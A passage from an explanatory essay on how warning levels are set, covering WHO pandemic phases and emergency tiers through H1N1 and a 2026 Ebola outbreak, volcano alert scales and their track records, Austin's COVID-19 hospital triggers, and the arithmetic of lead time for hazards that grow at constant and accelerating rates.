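The Fineberg committee interviewed Flynn and the *BMJ*'s editor, Fiona Godlee, and had full access to WHO's internal documents. It found no evidence that companies had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's advice or decisions. The timing of phase 6 supports this finding, because WHO could have declared it sooner if it had wanted to activate the contracts, but it waited until the evidence of sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. This evidence is a better answer to the charge about the declaration than to the *BMJ*'s complaint, since undisclosed payments are a fault even if they changed nothing. The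 committee also criticised WHO's procedures for disclosing and managing conflicts of interest.

The committee also called the phase structure "needlessly complex", with more stages than distinct responses. The 2009 plan called for the same preparations in phases 1 to 3, and for the same actions by an affected country in phases 5 and 6. The committee thought such phases were more useful for planning for a pandemic than for managing one. It also wanted a consistent and understandable measure of severity, though it accepted that one would be difficult to produce.

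Phase 6 correctly warned that a new virus would reach every region, but many people understood it as a warning of a pandemic like that of 1918, and in that sense it was a false alarm. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths by August 2010, and a CDC-led study later estimated the true number at between about 150,000 and 575,000. In the United States, 87 per cent of those who died were under 65, whereas seasonal flu mostly kills older people.

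### What WHO gained and lost by dropping the six phases

In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with the present four (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition), which it described as a continuum. Each country was to assess its own risk based on how the virus was behaving, how vulnerable its people were and how well its hospitals could cope, and then choose its response.

This solved several problems from 2009. A country facing a mild virus no longer had to follow a plan written for a deadly one. A country with a bad outbreak could act before the rest of the world was affected and relax its measures once its own wave had passed, even if the virus was still spreading elsewhere. WHO has since added a separate severity assessment, which rates how easily the virus spreads, how ill it makes people and how much it strains health services.

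But countries lost a signal they could agree on in advance. A government and a vaccine maker can write "phase 6" into a contract because both will know when it happens. A national risk assessment is harder to use this way, because the government controls it and it may take weeks of argument. The assessors also answer to a government that will bear the consequences of acting on their assessment, so they may be under pressure to wait.

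The change also left journalists and the public without a numbered phase to follow. In February 2020 a WHO spokesperson told Fortune (2020) that the organisation no longer used the six-phase system. By then, WHO's highest formal alarm was the international emergency, which it had already declared for COVID-19 in January.

### The emergency declaration and the tier above it

The International Health Regulations use two sets of criteria, one for countries and one for WHO. A country that discovers an outbreak must ask whether the outbreak has a serious effect on public health, is unusual or unexpected, could well spread abroad, and could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If any two of these are true, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, including human infection with a new type of flu, always require notification.

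WHO's director-general decides whether an event is an international emergency. To qualify, the event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated international response. The director-general considers the scientific evidence, information from affected countries, the advice of an Emergency Committee, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and disruption to international traffic.

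These criteria apply to any disease, and they are much less precise than the 2009 criteria. Two experts could agree on every case count and still disagree about whether an event is extraordinary. But they let the director-general consider severity, weak health systems or the lack of a vaccine, none of which could affect a pandemic phase. Until recently there was also only one level, so a regional epidemic and a global catastrophe received the same label.

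WHO's members agreed to add a second level on 1 June 2024, the date given in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which reproduces their amendments to the Regulations. The amendments took effect in September 2025. A *pandemic emergency* is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions, which Medical Xpress (2024) summarised when countries adopted them:

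- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid international action, with a higher degree of coordination.

All four conditions must hold. The second and third bring severity back but measure it by the strain on hospitals and societies instead of the death rate. Officials can see a full hospital before they know how many people have been infected. The strain depends on the country as well as the virus, so the same disease might exceed one health system's capacity but not another's. The phrase "high risk" allows WHO to declare a pandemic emergency before the damage occurs, so the declaration could serve as a warning level. But someone then has to forecast the damage,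 which WHO tried to avoid in 2009 by relying on observable events.

H1N1 would have been a hard case. On 11 June 2009 it clearly met the condition on spread. WHO considered its effects moderate, so a director-general could have argued that it failed the conditions on health systems and disruption. But the director-general could also have used reports from Mexican hospitals to justify a finding of high risk.

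### Ebola in 2026

According to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*, the mpox emergency that began in August 2024 ended on 5 September 2025. The new tier came into force two weeks later, and an epidemic of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested it in May 2026. The epidemic was caused by Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment.

Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared the Ebola outbreak an international emergency on 17 May. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) applies the criteria one by one. Ituri province then had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that many more infections had gone undetected. The virus had also crossed a border, since two travellers from Congo with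 no apparent link to each other had tested positive in Uganda's capital, Kampala, within 24 hours. WHO also considered the fighting in the area, the movement of people and the lack of a vaccine.

In April 2009 the Emergency Committee kept the pandemic phase at 3 because it wanted more information, but in May 2026 WHO treated missing information as part of the danger. Tedros consulted the health ministers of both countries and declared the emergency two days before the committee met, which no director-general had done before. WHO (2026) announced at a briefing on 20 May that the committee had agreed with him.

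Both also concluded that the epidemic was not a pandemic emergency, WHO's highest classification. Health Policy Watch noted that the ordinary declaration is now the second-highest alert. WHO did not say in May which of the four conditions the epidemic failed to meet, but the most likely one is spread. WHO rated the risk as high in Congo and the surrounding region and low for the world.

The epidemic then grew enormously within one country, Congo. In August the Emergency Committee called its growth a "grave concern", according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), but WHO again found that it did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. By 17 November Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, a death rate of almost 49 per cent, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Uganda had stopped its outbreak by then, and Kenya and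 Nigeria, which also had cases, were counting down to the end of theirs. WHO kept the international emergency in place. A week later Congo had over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

So a disease that killed nearly half of its confirmed patients stayed below the top level, while a virus that most people recovered from without treatment had reached it in 2009. That is reasonable if the top level is meant to tell every country that it may soon be affected, but it misleads people who take the levels to show how much help an epidemic needs. The early declaration did not bring enough help to stop this epidemic. The Independent Panel's *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026), published about 100 days after the declaration, warned that the outbreak could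 become the deadliest Ebola outbreak in history and called for more money, better coordination and wider access to medical tools.

Governments also plan to tie vaccine supplies to the new tier. Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in 2025, participating manufacturers would offer WHO a fifth of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. The declaration would then trigger supplies somewhat as phase 6 did under the contracts of 2009, but for countries that could not afford their own contracts. Governments are still negotiating the rules and have set themselves a deadline of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

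## Volcanoes: setting levels when the danger point cannot be measured

Nobody can stop an eruption, so the usual response is to move people out of its way. The danger point is when too little time is left to move them, and it depends on when the eruption will start. Volcanologists have no fixed threshold, such as a melting point, to work back from. They rely on indirect signs that magma (molten rock underground) is rising and may reach the surface.

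### What observatories measure

Rising magma cracks the rock around it, pushes up the ground and gives off gas. Observatories therefore record earthquakes with seismometers, track the shape of the ground with GPS receivers, tiltmeters and satellite radar, and measure how much sulphur dioxide a volcano releases. Scientists in Alaska have relied mostly on earthquakes, according to Cameron, Prejean and colleagues (2018), in *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness*. They look for changes in the number, size and frequency (pitch) of the earthquakes.

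Volcanoes often produce high readings without erupting. In May 1991, scientists at Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines could not distinguish its earthquakes from those at Rabaul in Papua New Guinea, Long Valley in California and the Phlegraean Fields in Italy. Similar activity had gone on for years at those three places without an eruption.

Readings can also fall just before an eruption. Earthquakes may become rarer once magma has broken through most of the rock above it, or when it loses gas, stiffens and pauses near the surface. At Asama in Japan, one type of low-frequency earthquake dropped from about 30 a day to six or fewer in the five days before a small eruption in August 2019, and the crater floor cooled. Takagi and Yamasato suggest in *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities* that a blockage had trapped hot gas below the crater. Anyone who counted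 only those earthquakes would have thought the volcano was calming down.

Unrest can last from minutes to decades, according to PreventionWeb's *From rest to eruption*, and its length varies even at a single volcano. The Alaska Volcano Observatory gave 130 days' warning of Redoubt's eruption in 2009 but less than a day's warning in 1989. At Okmok in 2008, a dense network of seismometers picked up less than two hours of clear signs before the eruption.

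An observatory can learn from experience if its volcano erupts often. An automatic alarm based on slight ground movements gave timely warning of 22 of 24 eruptions over ten years and was late for the other two, according to the science news site Sciworthy. Few volcanoes erupt that often, and about half of the Japanese volcanoes with alert levels have never erupted while scientists were observing them.

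### The American scale

The US levels avoid the problem of timing by describing the volcano's present state. The Alaska Volcano Observatory defines them and the matching aviation colours roughly as follows:

| Ground level and colour | Unrest | Eruption: ground level | Eruption: aviation colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, Green | Background only | None | None |
| Advisory, Yellow | Above the known background | None | None |
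| Watch, Orange | Heightened or escalating, with more chance of an eruption | Under way, with limited hazards | Under way, with little or no ash |
| Warning, Red | An eruption is imminent | Hazardous, under way or suspected | Under way or suspected, with significant ash |

The definitions of Watch and Orange state that the timeframe is uncertain. In 1997 the Alaskan observatory added to Yellow a forecast that an eruption was possible in the next few weeks, but it dropped the forecast when it adopted the present system in 2007.

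Scientists in Alaska devised the colours during Redoubt's eruption of 1989 to 1990. In December 1989 a passenger jet flew into the ash and lost power in all four engines. It landed safely in Anchorage with $80 million of damage. The ground level and the colour usually change together, according to the USGS, but they can differ. If lava were heading for a town but the volcano were producing little ash, the observatory could set Warning for residents and Orange for pilots.

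The aviation colours are the only international standard. The World Organization of Volcano Observatories' *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world* explains that volcanoes, monitoring equipment, languages and the meanings people give to colours differ too much for a single scale for alerts on the ground.

### Pinatubo, 1991

Pinatubo had been quiet for about 500 years, and many nearby residents did not believe it was a volcano. On 2 April 1991, explosions opened new steam vents. The Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) recommended evacuating villages within 10 kilometres, and a USGS team joined PHIVOLCS three weeks later. *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, describes what the joint team did next.

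The scientists had no earlier measurements from Pinatubo, so they decided that they could not promise a prediction. On 13 May they introduced five levels instead:

| Level | Signs | Stated meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-level unrest | No eruption imminent |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with evidence of magma | Could eventually lead to an eruption |
| 3 | High and increasing unrest | Eruption possible within two weeks if the trend continues |
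| 4 | Intense unrest, with continuous tremor or many low-frequency earthquakes | Eruption possible within 24 hours |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress |

None of the signs had a numerical threshold. In case a decline in activity was only a lull before an eruption, the team planned to wait a week before lowering the alert from Level 4 to Level 3, and 72 hours before lowering it from Level 3 to Level 2.

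Pinatubo was at Level 2 when scientists introduced the scale. That day, they measured its sulphur dioxide emissions from a US Air Force helicopter at about 500 tonnes a day. Emissions increased about tenfold over the next two weeks, which the scientists took as a sign that magma was rising. Later analysis suggested another explanation, that underground water had been absorbing the gas and was boiling away.

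On 3 June they considered Level 3 but decided to wait. Events then moved quickly:

| Date | Level or event | Radius PHIVOLCS advised people to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Level 3 | 10 km |
| 7 June | Level 4 | 10 km |
| 9 June | Level 5 | 20 km |
| 12 June | First large explosions | 20 km |
| 14 June | Explosions continue | 30 km |
| 15 June | Main eruption | 40 km |

Level 3 came seven days before the first large explosions, within its two-week window, and Level 4 came five days before them. When 24 hours passed after the Level 4 alert without an explosion, journalists complained that the prediction had failed. The team had chosen "possible" to mean that an eruption might happen, but many people understood it as a forecast. One military commander thought he had 24 hours to evacuate Clark Air Base.

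The team raised Pinatubo to Level 5 after observers mistakenly reported a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot gas and rock. Newhall, one of the USGS scientists, later called this step "premature, but helpful", because it persuaded more people to leave. The next day the Americans moved 14,500 people out of Clark. The mayor of nearby Angeles City accused them of overreacting.

More than 60,000 people had fled by the time of the main eruption. Between 200 and 300 died, about 180 of them when roofs collapsed under ash soaked by a typhoon. Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that more than 20,000 people escaped certain death, while USGS's *Remembering Mount Pinatubo 25 Years Ago* credits the forecast with saving more than 5,000 lives. Even by the lower estimate, this was a great success, but it was partly due to luck. A false report of new lava contributed to the move to Level 3, and the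 scientists became confident of an eruption only on 6 June, six days before the large explosions.

The scale worked less well in 1992. That July, a lava dome began to grow in the crater. This was technically an eruption, so PHIVOLCS went straight from Level 3 to Level 5 and stayed there until December. Residents could see no eruption, and the scientists thought they had lost some of the trust they had earned in 1991. They had meant Level 5 for large explosive eruptions but had left out those words when they simplified the text.

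In December 1992 they reserved Level 5 for hazardous explosions and moved dome growth to Level 4. They also replaced "within two weeks" with "days to weeks" and "within 24 hours" with "hours to days". The new wording was easier to defend but less useful to officials arranging transport for an evacuation.

### Scales that prescribe action

At Pinatubo, civil and military authorities based their own evacuation plans on the alert levels. Some other scales specify actions themselves. About 29 per cent of the systems in *VALID*, a database of volcano alert systems, link levels to evacuations, closures or limits on land use.

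In Japan, people are told to stay away from the crater at Level 2 and from the volcano at Level 3. At Level 4 elderly people and others who need more time evacuate, and at Level 5 everyone in the danger area does, according to the Japan National Tourism Organization's *Volcanic Warning / Eruption Alert*. Councils of local officials, volcanologists and other experts agree on the danger areas and the timing of evacuations in advance. In August 2026 the Japan Meteorological Agency raised Mount Aso to Level 3 because of stronger tremor and rapidly increasing gas. The decision also banned entry to the mountain, according to Jiji Press' *Volcanic Alert for Mount Aso in Kumamoto Raised to Level 3* (2026).

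New Zealand's scale, like the American one, describes the state of the volcano. Papale explains in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* that scientists there have added a Volcanic Unrest Index from 0 to 4, based on ten kinds of measurement covering earthquakes, ground movement, heat and gas. A score of 2 or more counts as unrest. The index clarifies what "unrest" means, but its designers do not intend it as a forecast. Somebody else still has to decide whether visitors may go near the crater, as they were doing at Whakaari when it erupted in 2019.

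A scale that prescribes action needs a clear rule for when to move up. Takagi and Yamasato illustrate how JMA chooses one. Suppose a volcano has erupted three times, and the busiest days beforehand had 60, 70 and 30 earthquakes. JMA would set the threshold for Level 2 at 30 a day, low enough to have caught all three eruptions. If the volcano once had 40 earthquakes in a day and did not erupt, JMA would accept that the rule may produce false alarms. For a volcano with no recorded eruptions, JMA borrows a threshold from a similar volcano or uses the most abnormal reading so far.

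This method fails if the next eruption has weaker warning signs than the earlier ones. In September 2014, Mount Ontake erupted while hikers were near the summit, and 63 people died. JMA had kept the volcano at Level 1, the lowest, because the signs were weaker than those before its previous eruption, in 2007. At Level 1 there was no instruction to stay away from the crater. JMA then re-examined its criteria for every volcano and gradually revised and published them from 2016.

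JMA has also added a rule for a blocked vent at Asama, where the level was still 1 when the volcano erupted in August 2019. Roughly, it now goes to Level 2 if low-frequency earthquakes have averaged at least 25 a day for a month and then fall to a tenth of their usual rate, while high-frequency earthquakes rise to 1.7 times their usual rate. The rule would have given 75 hours' warning of the first of two eruptions that month. But its designers found the thresholds by trial and error, using those same two eruptions, so the rule can only be properly tested on future ones.

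### How often the warnings came in time

Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, compared alert levels with 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. They followed each volcano's level from 30 days before the eruption until its end:

| Result | What happened to the level | Eruptions |
|---|---|---|
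| Missed | It did not change before or during the eruption | 75 |
| Too late | It first rose after the eruption began | 76 |
| Premature | It rose, then fell again before the eruption | 5 |
| Almost | It rose beforehand, but not high enough | 28 |
| Timely | It rose in steps to a suitably high level beforehand | 10 |

Winson and colleagues count the last two groups as successes, which gives 38 of 194 eruptions, a share they round to 19 per cent. Observatories had raised the alert to a suitably high level before only ten eruptions.

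A third of the 178 alerts, about 59, ended without an eruption. These were false alarms, but Winson and colleagues consider them appropriate because the volcanoes were restless. If they count as successes, 97 alerts were right, or 55 per cent. Adding the 75 eruptions for which nobody issued an alert to the total lowers the share to 38 per cent.

Observatories did better with large eruptions. They succeeded in about 30 per cent of those that scored at least 3 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, a scale of eruption size. Small eruptions include bursts of steam that may give no detectable warning. Observatories also succeeded more often at volcanoes with closed vents (29 per cent) than at those with open ones (15 per cent). Magma has to break rock to escape from a closed vent, which produces stronger signs. But it can break some rock and then stop. At volcanoes with closed vents, 42 per cent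 of alerts ended without an eruption, compared with 28 per cent at those with open ones.

Better monitoring helped too. The success rate was 14 per cent at volcanoes with one or two seismometers close by and 43 per cent at those with three or four, usually alongside GPS or gas measurements. This comparison is rough because Winson and colleagues knew each volcano's most recent equipment but not what it had when it erupted.

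They advised observatories to raise levels more freely, because missed and late alerts outnumbered premature ones by 151 to 5. The 59 alerts without an eruption are a fairer measure of the downside of this advice, but missed and late alerts still outnumbered them by about two and a half to one.

Cameron and colleagues similarly studied 53 eruptions in Alaska from 1989 to 2017. They counted any formal warning before an eruption as a success, even if it raised the colour only to Yellow. The observatory gave such a warning before seven of 21 eruptions at volcanoes with a working seismometer network and two of 32 at those without one.

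Again, long-quiet volcanoes were easier to forecast. The observatory forecast all four magma eruptions at monitored volcanoes that had been quiet for more than 15 years, but only three of 16 eruptions at those that erupted more often. It has never forecast the start of an eruption at Pavlof, one of the most active. Magma there probably rises through a hot, open channel without building up pressure in the surrounding rock.

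First alerts in Alaska have also been a poor guide to what happens next. At monitored volcanoes, the observatory raised the alert from Green to Yellow 31 times. An eruption followed in six cases and had already begun in eight. The other 17 had no confirmed eruption. More recently, The Watchers reported that Mount Spurr returned to Normal in August 2025 after prolonged unrest.

A late warning matters less at a remote volcano, where the main danger is to aircraft. Pilots can change course much faster than a town can evacuate, so the observatory can still protect many of them by detecting an eruption quickly. When it failed to forecast an eruption at a monitored volcano, its delay averaged about six hours in the last ten years of the study. No known eruption has gone without a notice since 2002.

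Takagi and Yamasato's newer study covers 69 periods of unrest at Japanese volcanoes between December 2007 and March 2025. JMA raised the warning level before 14 eruptions, missed another 10, and raised the level 45 times when no eruption followed. It therefore warned of 58 per cent of the eruptions, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were followed by an eruption.

They combine these results in a *threat score*, which weather forecasters also use. It is the number of successful warnings divided by the total of successes, false alarms and misses:

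14 ÷ (14 + 45 + 10) = 0.20

They call this consistent with Winson and colleagues' 19 per cent, but that figure ignores false alarms. The comparable Japanese figure is 58 per cent. Converted to a threat score, Winson and colleagues' results come to about 0.15. Japan probably does better partly because all the volcanoes in its study are continuously monitored.

### Levels or probabilities

Papale, an Italian volcanologist, argues that scientists at dangerous volcanoes near cities should stop setting warning levels. Volcanoes do not change in steps, so he thinks levels are useful only because people attach actions to them. A scientist who raises the level is therefore helping to decide whether to close a resort or empty a town, and in most countries nobody has given scientists that authority. Words such as "elevated" and "heightened" also leave scientists a lot of discretion, which social worries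 can influence.

Winson and colleagues found some evidence of this. In one unnamed country, alerts succeeded for 45 per cent of eruptions where more than a million people lived within 30 kilometres, and for about 21 per cent of other eruptions. In 2013 Indonesian scientists held Sinabung below the top level while it sent ash 7 to 10 kilometres high, because few people on the ground were in danger. That was a sensible way to avoid a needless evacuation, but it meant that the level reflected the danger to people as well as the state of the volcano.

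Papale wants scientists to publish the probability of an eruption, with a range of uncertainty, and to update it as new readings arrive. Officials would weigh that probability against the downsides of acting and choose their own thresholds. He would accept alert levels if officials defined and set them. In a 2014 exercise at the Phlegraean Fields, near Naples, scientists calculated each day the probability that magma was causing the unrest and that an eruption would come within a week.

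The Pinatubo team tried probabilities as well as levels. On 17 May 1991 it showed officials a *probability tree*, which splits the future into branches. For example, if there is a 50 per cent chance of an eruption, and a 40 per cent chance that an eruption would be large, the chance of a large eruption is 20 per cent. The scientists worried that putting numbers on their subjective estimates made them seem to understand the volcano better than they did. They never learned whether officials used the tree. Most evacuations relied on the levels, together with hazard maps and recommended distances.

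This weakens Papale's argument that levels convey too much confidence, since a probability can do the same. Giving a range of uncertainty would be more honest, but most people the Pinatubo team spoke to wanted a best guess and could not easily use anything else. Probabilities would not remove the social pressure either. If everyone knows that the mayor will evacuate the town at 10 per cent, a scientist hesitating between 9 and 11 per cent faces much the same pressure as one hesitating between Levels 3 and 4.

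Papale himself would keep simple levels for aviation and for volcanoes with few people nearby. Diverting a plane does so little harm compared with losing one that even a small chance of ash justifies it, and pilots need the message quickly. Near cities, the best argument for levels is that people can prepare for them. A hospital can plan what to do at Level 3 long before anyone knows when it will come. Japan's councils partly answer Papale's objection about authority, because local officials help choose the actions in advance, although JMA still decides when to raise the level.

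An observatory could publish both a warning level and a probability, using the level to start the agreed actions and the probability to show how likely its scientists think an eruption is. The probability would be hard to check at a volcano like Pinatubo. If scientists give a 30 per cent chance of an eruption and one happens, one case cannot show whether 30 per cent was right, and the next chance to test their forecasts may be centuries away.

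## How far below: lead time when the hazard is growing

If people know how fast a hazard is growing and how long their response takes, they can calculate the right warning level. There is one simple equation for hazards whose doubling time stays constant and another for hazards whose doubling time keeps shrinking.

### Growth at a constant rate

Early in an epidemic, the number of patients tends to double at regular intervals, because each infected person infects about the same number of others. The number of doublings during a response is the response time divided by the doubling time. The number of patients when the response begins therefore has to be low enough to double that many times without passing the danger point:

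warning level = danger point × 2^(−response time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a city has 1,000 hospital beds, and new restrictions take 15 days to stop the rise in patients. If the number of patients doubles every five days, it will double three times before the restrictions work, so the city has to act at 1,000 ÷ 8, or 125 patients. If it doubles every three days, there will be five doublings, and the city has to act at 31 patients. Even at the slower rate, a city that waited for 900 patients would have about 18 hours before its beds were full.

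Another 1,000 beds would double the warning level but give the city only one more doubling time, which is three or five days. An error in the estimated growth rate has a larger effect. If officials set the level at 125 because they expect a doubling time of five days, and it is actually three, they will have 4,000 patients by the time the restrictions work.

### The Austin triggers

In spring 2020, the mayor of Austin, Texas, and the head of the county government asked modellers for a trigger of this kind. In *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) simulated the epidemic in the metropolitan area of about 2.2 million people. They searched for the trigger that would need the fewest days of lockdown while keeping the chance of running out of hospital beds to 1 per cent or less.

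Their trigger used daily COVID-19 hospital admissions, averaged over a week, rather than confirmed cases, which rise and fall with the amount of testing, or deaths, which come weeks after infection. A lockdown would start when average admissions passed 80 a day, or 215 from October 2020. It would end when the average fell back below the trigger and patients filled less than 60 per cent of the 3,240 beds the modellers thought the area could provide. The later trigger was probably higher because many people in the simulation had recovered by then, which slowed the spread.

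Eighty admissions a day is far below the danger point. Patients admitted at that rate would fill 720 beds, or 22 per cent of the total, if each stayed nine days. But people infected before a lockdown keep arriving at hospital after it begins. In the main simulation, the lockdown started in mid-June and hospitals were fullest in late July.

The plan required an average of 135 days of lockdown up to September 2021, including the lockdown that had already taken place. A more cautious trigger of 50 admissions would also have protected the hospitals, but would have added more than 150 days of lockdown. The chosen trigger was meant to use most of the margin. There was an 80 per cent chance that patients would fill more than four-fifths of the beds at some point, and a 2 per cent chance that they would fill more than nine-tenths.

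These numbers depended on people at high risk reducing their exposure by 95 per cent. If they reduced it by only 80 per cent, the best triggers fell to 30 and 110, and the time in lockdown rose to 346 days. Duque and colleagues also assumed that people would change their behaviour as soon as a lockdown began. Any delay would lengthen the response time, so the trigger would have to be lower.

Austin adopted a five-stage version in May 2020, with the strictest stage starting at 70 admissions a day. At the end of June it replaced that threshold with a range of 70 to 123, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin Public Health revises risk-based guidelines chart*. The faster admissions were rising, the lower in the range the city would act, as the formula for constant growth requires. The change also reflected a new estimate from the hospitals that they had about 1,500 beds for COVID-19 patients.

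However, the average was already 55 when the city made this change, as Pagano (2020) reported in *City revises Covid-19 guidelines chart*. The new range also left more to judgement. A week later the average reached about 75. Mayor Steve Adler told KVUE, a local television station, that the strictest stage would begin only when the health authority, Mark Escott, said so. Escott held off, and by 21 July the average had fallen to 63.4, according to Community Impact's *As coronavirus cases trend downward, Austin's top doc warns it's not time* (2020). New mask rules and other restrictions had slowed the spread without a full lockdown.

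The danger point also moved. Yang, Sürer and colleagues explain in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (2021) that intensive care would run out before ordinary beds. In June the hospitals estimated they could treat 331 COVID-19 patients in intensive care. In October they lowered this to 200 because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. At a constant growth rate, patient numbers would reach the lower limit about three-quarters of a doubling time sooner. The modellers found that the city should lower its triggers for the two strictest stages. To protect public trust, the city waited to announce the change until admissions began to rise.

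Austin entered the strictest stage on 23 December 2020. The number of patients in intensive care peaked 20 days later, just below 200. Yang and colleagues write that the system prevented an overwhelming surge, "but just barely". By March 2021, Austin's county had reported 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 for Texas. The triggers may have contributed to the lower death rate, but the county also differs from the rest of the state in other ways.

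They also simulated other rules for Austin, assuming 331 intensive care beds:

| When the strictest stage begins | Chance of running out of intensive care beds | Median days in the strictest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Over 120 admissions a day, after three milder stages | 2.7% | 14 |
| Over 90 admissions a day, after one milder stage | 1.7% | 65 |
| COVID-19 patients in over 60% of intensive care beds (France's rule) | 38% | 39 |
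| Over 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people (a Harvard proposal) | 0% | 42 |

Although France's rule leaves 40 per cent of the beds free, it acted late because beds fill up after admissions rise. It needed more days of the strictest measures than the first rule and still gave hospitals much less protection. The first rule could wait for 120 admissions, probably because the milder stages, which began at 10 and 20, had already slowed the growth.

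### Growth that speeds itself up

Some hazards grow faster as they get bigger. A simple equation for this is:

dx/dt = kx²

Here x is the size of the hazard, dx/dt is how fast it is growing, and k is a constant. The hazard's percentage growth per day is proportional to x, so it doubles when the hazard doubles. With a constant doubling time, that percentage would stay the same.

The equation is easiest to solve by following 1/x, which falls by exactly k each day. During the response it falls by k × response time. For the hazard to stay below the danger point, 1/x therefore has to start at least that far above 1/danger point, which gives:

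warning level = 1 ÷ (1/danger point + k × response time)

Suppose x is 1 today and k is 0.1 per day. After five days 1/x has fallen from 1 to 0.5, so the hazard has doubled to 2. It reaches 4 after another two and a half days, and 8 after another day and a quarter. On day 10, 1/x reaches zero and the equation gives an infinitely large hazard. A real hazard would run out of something before then, such as fuel or people to infect, but it could still become very large very quickly.

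If the response takes four days, the warning levels are:

| Danger point | Warning level | Warning level as a share of the danger point | Lead time if the warning comes at half the danger point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 20% | 1 day |
| 100 | 2.44 | 2.4% | 2.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 2.49 | 0.25% | 14 minutes |
| Infinite | 2.50 | – | – |

Even if people could tolerate a hazard of any size, they would have to act by the time it reached 2.5, because it would go from there to infinity in four days. Better defences that raise the danger point from 10 to 1,000 barely change when people must act. If the doubling time were constant, the same improvement would raise the warning level a hundredfold.

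A fixed percentage margin is misleading. At a constant growth rate, a warning at half the danger point gives one doubling time to respond. If the growth rate rises as the hazard grows, the same warning gives less time the higher the danger point is.

It can be hard to tell early on which kind of growth is happening. In the example, the hazard at first grows at 10 per cent a day. A planner who assumed this rate would stay constant, with a danger point of 100 and a four-day response, would set the warning level at 67, but the hazard would go from 67 to 100 in about 70 minutes.

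### Forecasting eruptions with the same equation

As rock under a volcano starts to fail, small cracks grow and join up, which makes further cracking easier. Voight and Cornelius (1991), in *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time*, describe this acceleration with an equation that has two constants, one of them an exponent. When the exponent is 2, the equation is dx/dt = kx², where x can be the number of earthquakes a day, or the rate at which the ground moves or gas escapes.

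Since 1/x falls in a straight line, scientists can use the *inverse-rate method*, plotting 1/x and extending the line to zero to estimate when the rock will fail. Suppose a volcano has 20 earthquakes a day, and 40 a day ten days later. Then 1/x has fallen from 0.05 to 0.025, and if it keeps falling at that rate, it will reach zero after another ten days. If the earthquakes were instead doubling every ten days, there would be 80 a day by then, and scientists could not use the trend to estimate a failure date.

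The time left also equals the current rate divided by how quickly that rate is rising. At 40 earthquakes a day, the equation gives a daily increase of four, so the time left is 40 ÷ 4 = 10 days.

Real earthquake counts vary by chance, and small differences can change the forecast by days. A second count of 45 would have given a forecast of eight days instead of ten, and a count of 35 would have given about 13. The forecast usually becomes more precise as earthquakes become more frequent, but by then less time is left.

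Most of the early evidence for the method came from applying it to past events. Voight and Cornelius showed how it "might have been used" to predict two periods of lava-dome growth at Mount St Helens in 1985 and 1986, and two explosive eruptions at Redoubt in 1989 and 1990. Twenty years later, Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, noted that scientists routinely applied the method to past events but had never formally evaluated its performance. They tested it on artificial data, laboratory experiments and volcanoes, and found that its assumptions about random error did not fit the data. Aji, Taisne and Chardot, in *Forecasting the onset of volcanic eruptions using the increase in seismicity*, say it has had "varying degrees of success".

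Forecasting an eruption is much easier in hindsight. An analyst who knows when a volcano erupted can choose the point where activity began to accelerate and ignore the times when similar activity died away, while a scientist on duty does not know whether the acceleration will continue.

At the Phlegraean Fields, the ground rose 1.85 metres between 1982 and 1984, and thousands of earthquakes led the authorities to evacuate part of Pozzuoli. No eruption followed, and the ground sank for about 20 years. It has been rising again since 2005, and *The Failure Forecast Method applied to the GPS and seismic data* estimates a failure time from the new acceleration. The estimate helps show how urgent the situation could become, but it assumes the acceleration will continue.

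### Reactor period and delayed neutrons

Reactor operators also divide the reactor's current power by how quickly it is rising, and call the result the *reactor period*. When power grows at a constant percentage rate, the period is the time it takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

In a chain reaction, neutrons released when atoms split then split other atoms. An excess reactivity of 0.1 per cent means, roughly, that each generation of neutrons is 0.1 per cent larger than the last, and a generation can last just a ten-thousandth of a second. If all neutrons appeared immediately, power would grow by a factor of e every tenth of a second. In one second it would grow about 22,000-fold, according to *Lecture 19 notes* from a Brigham Young University course.

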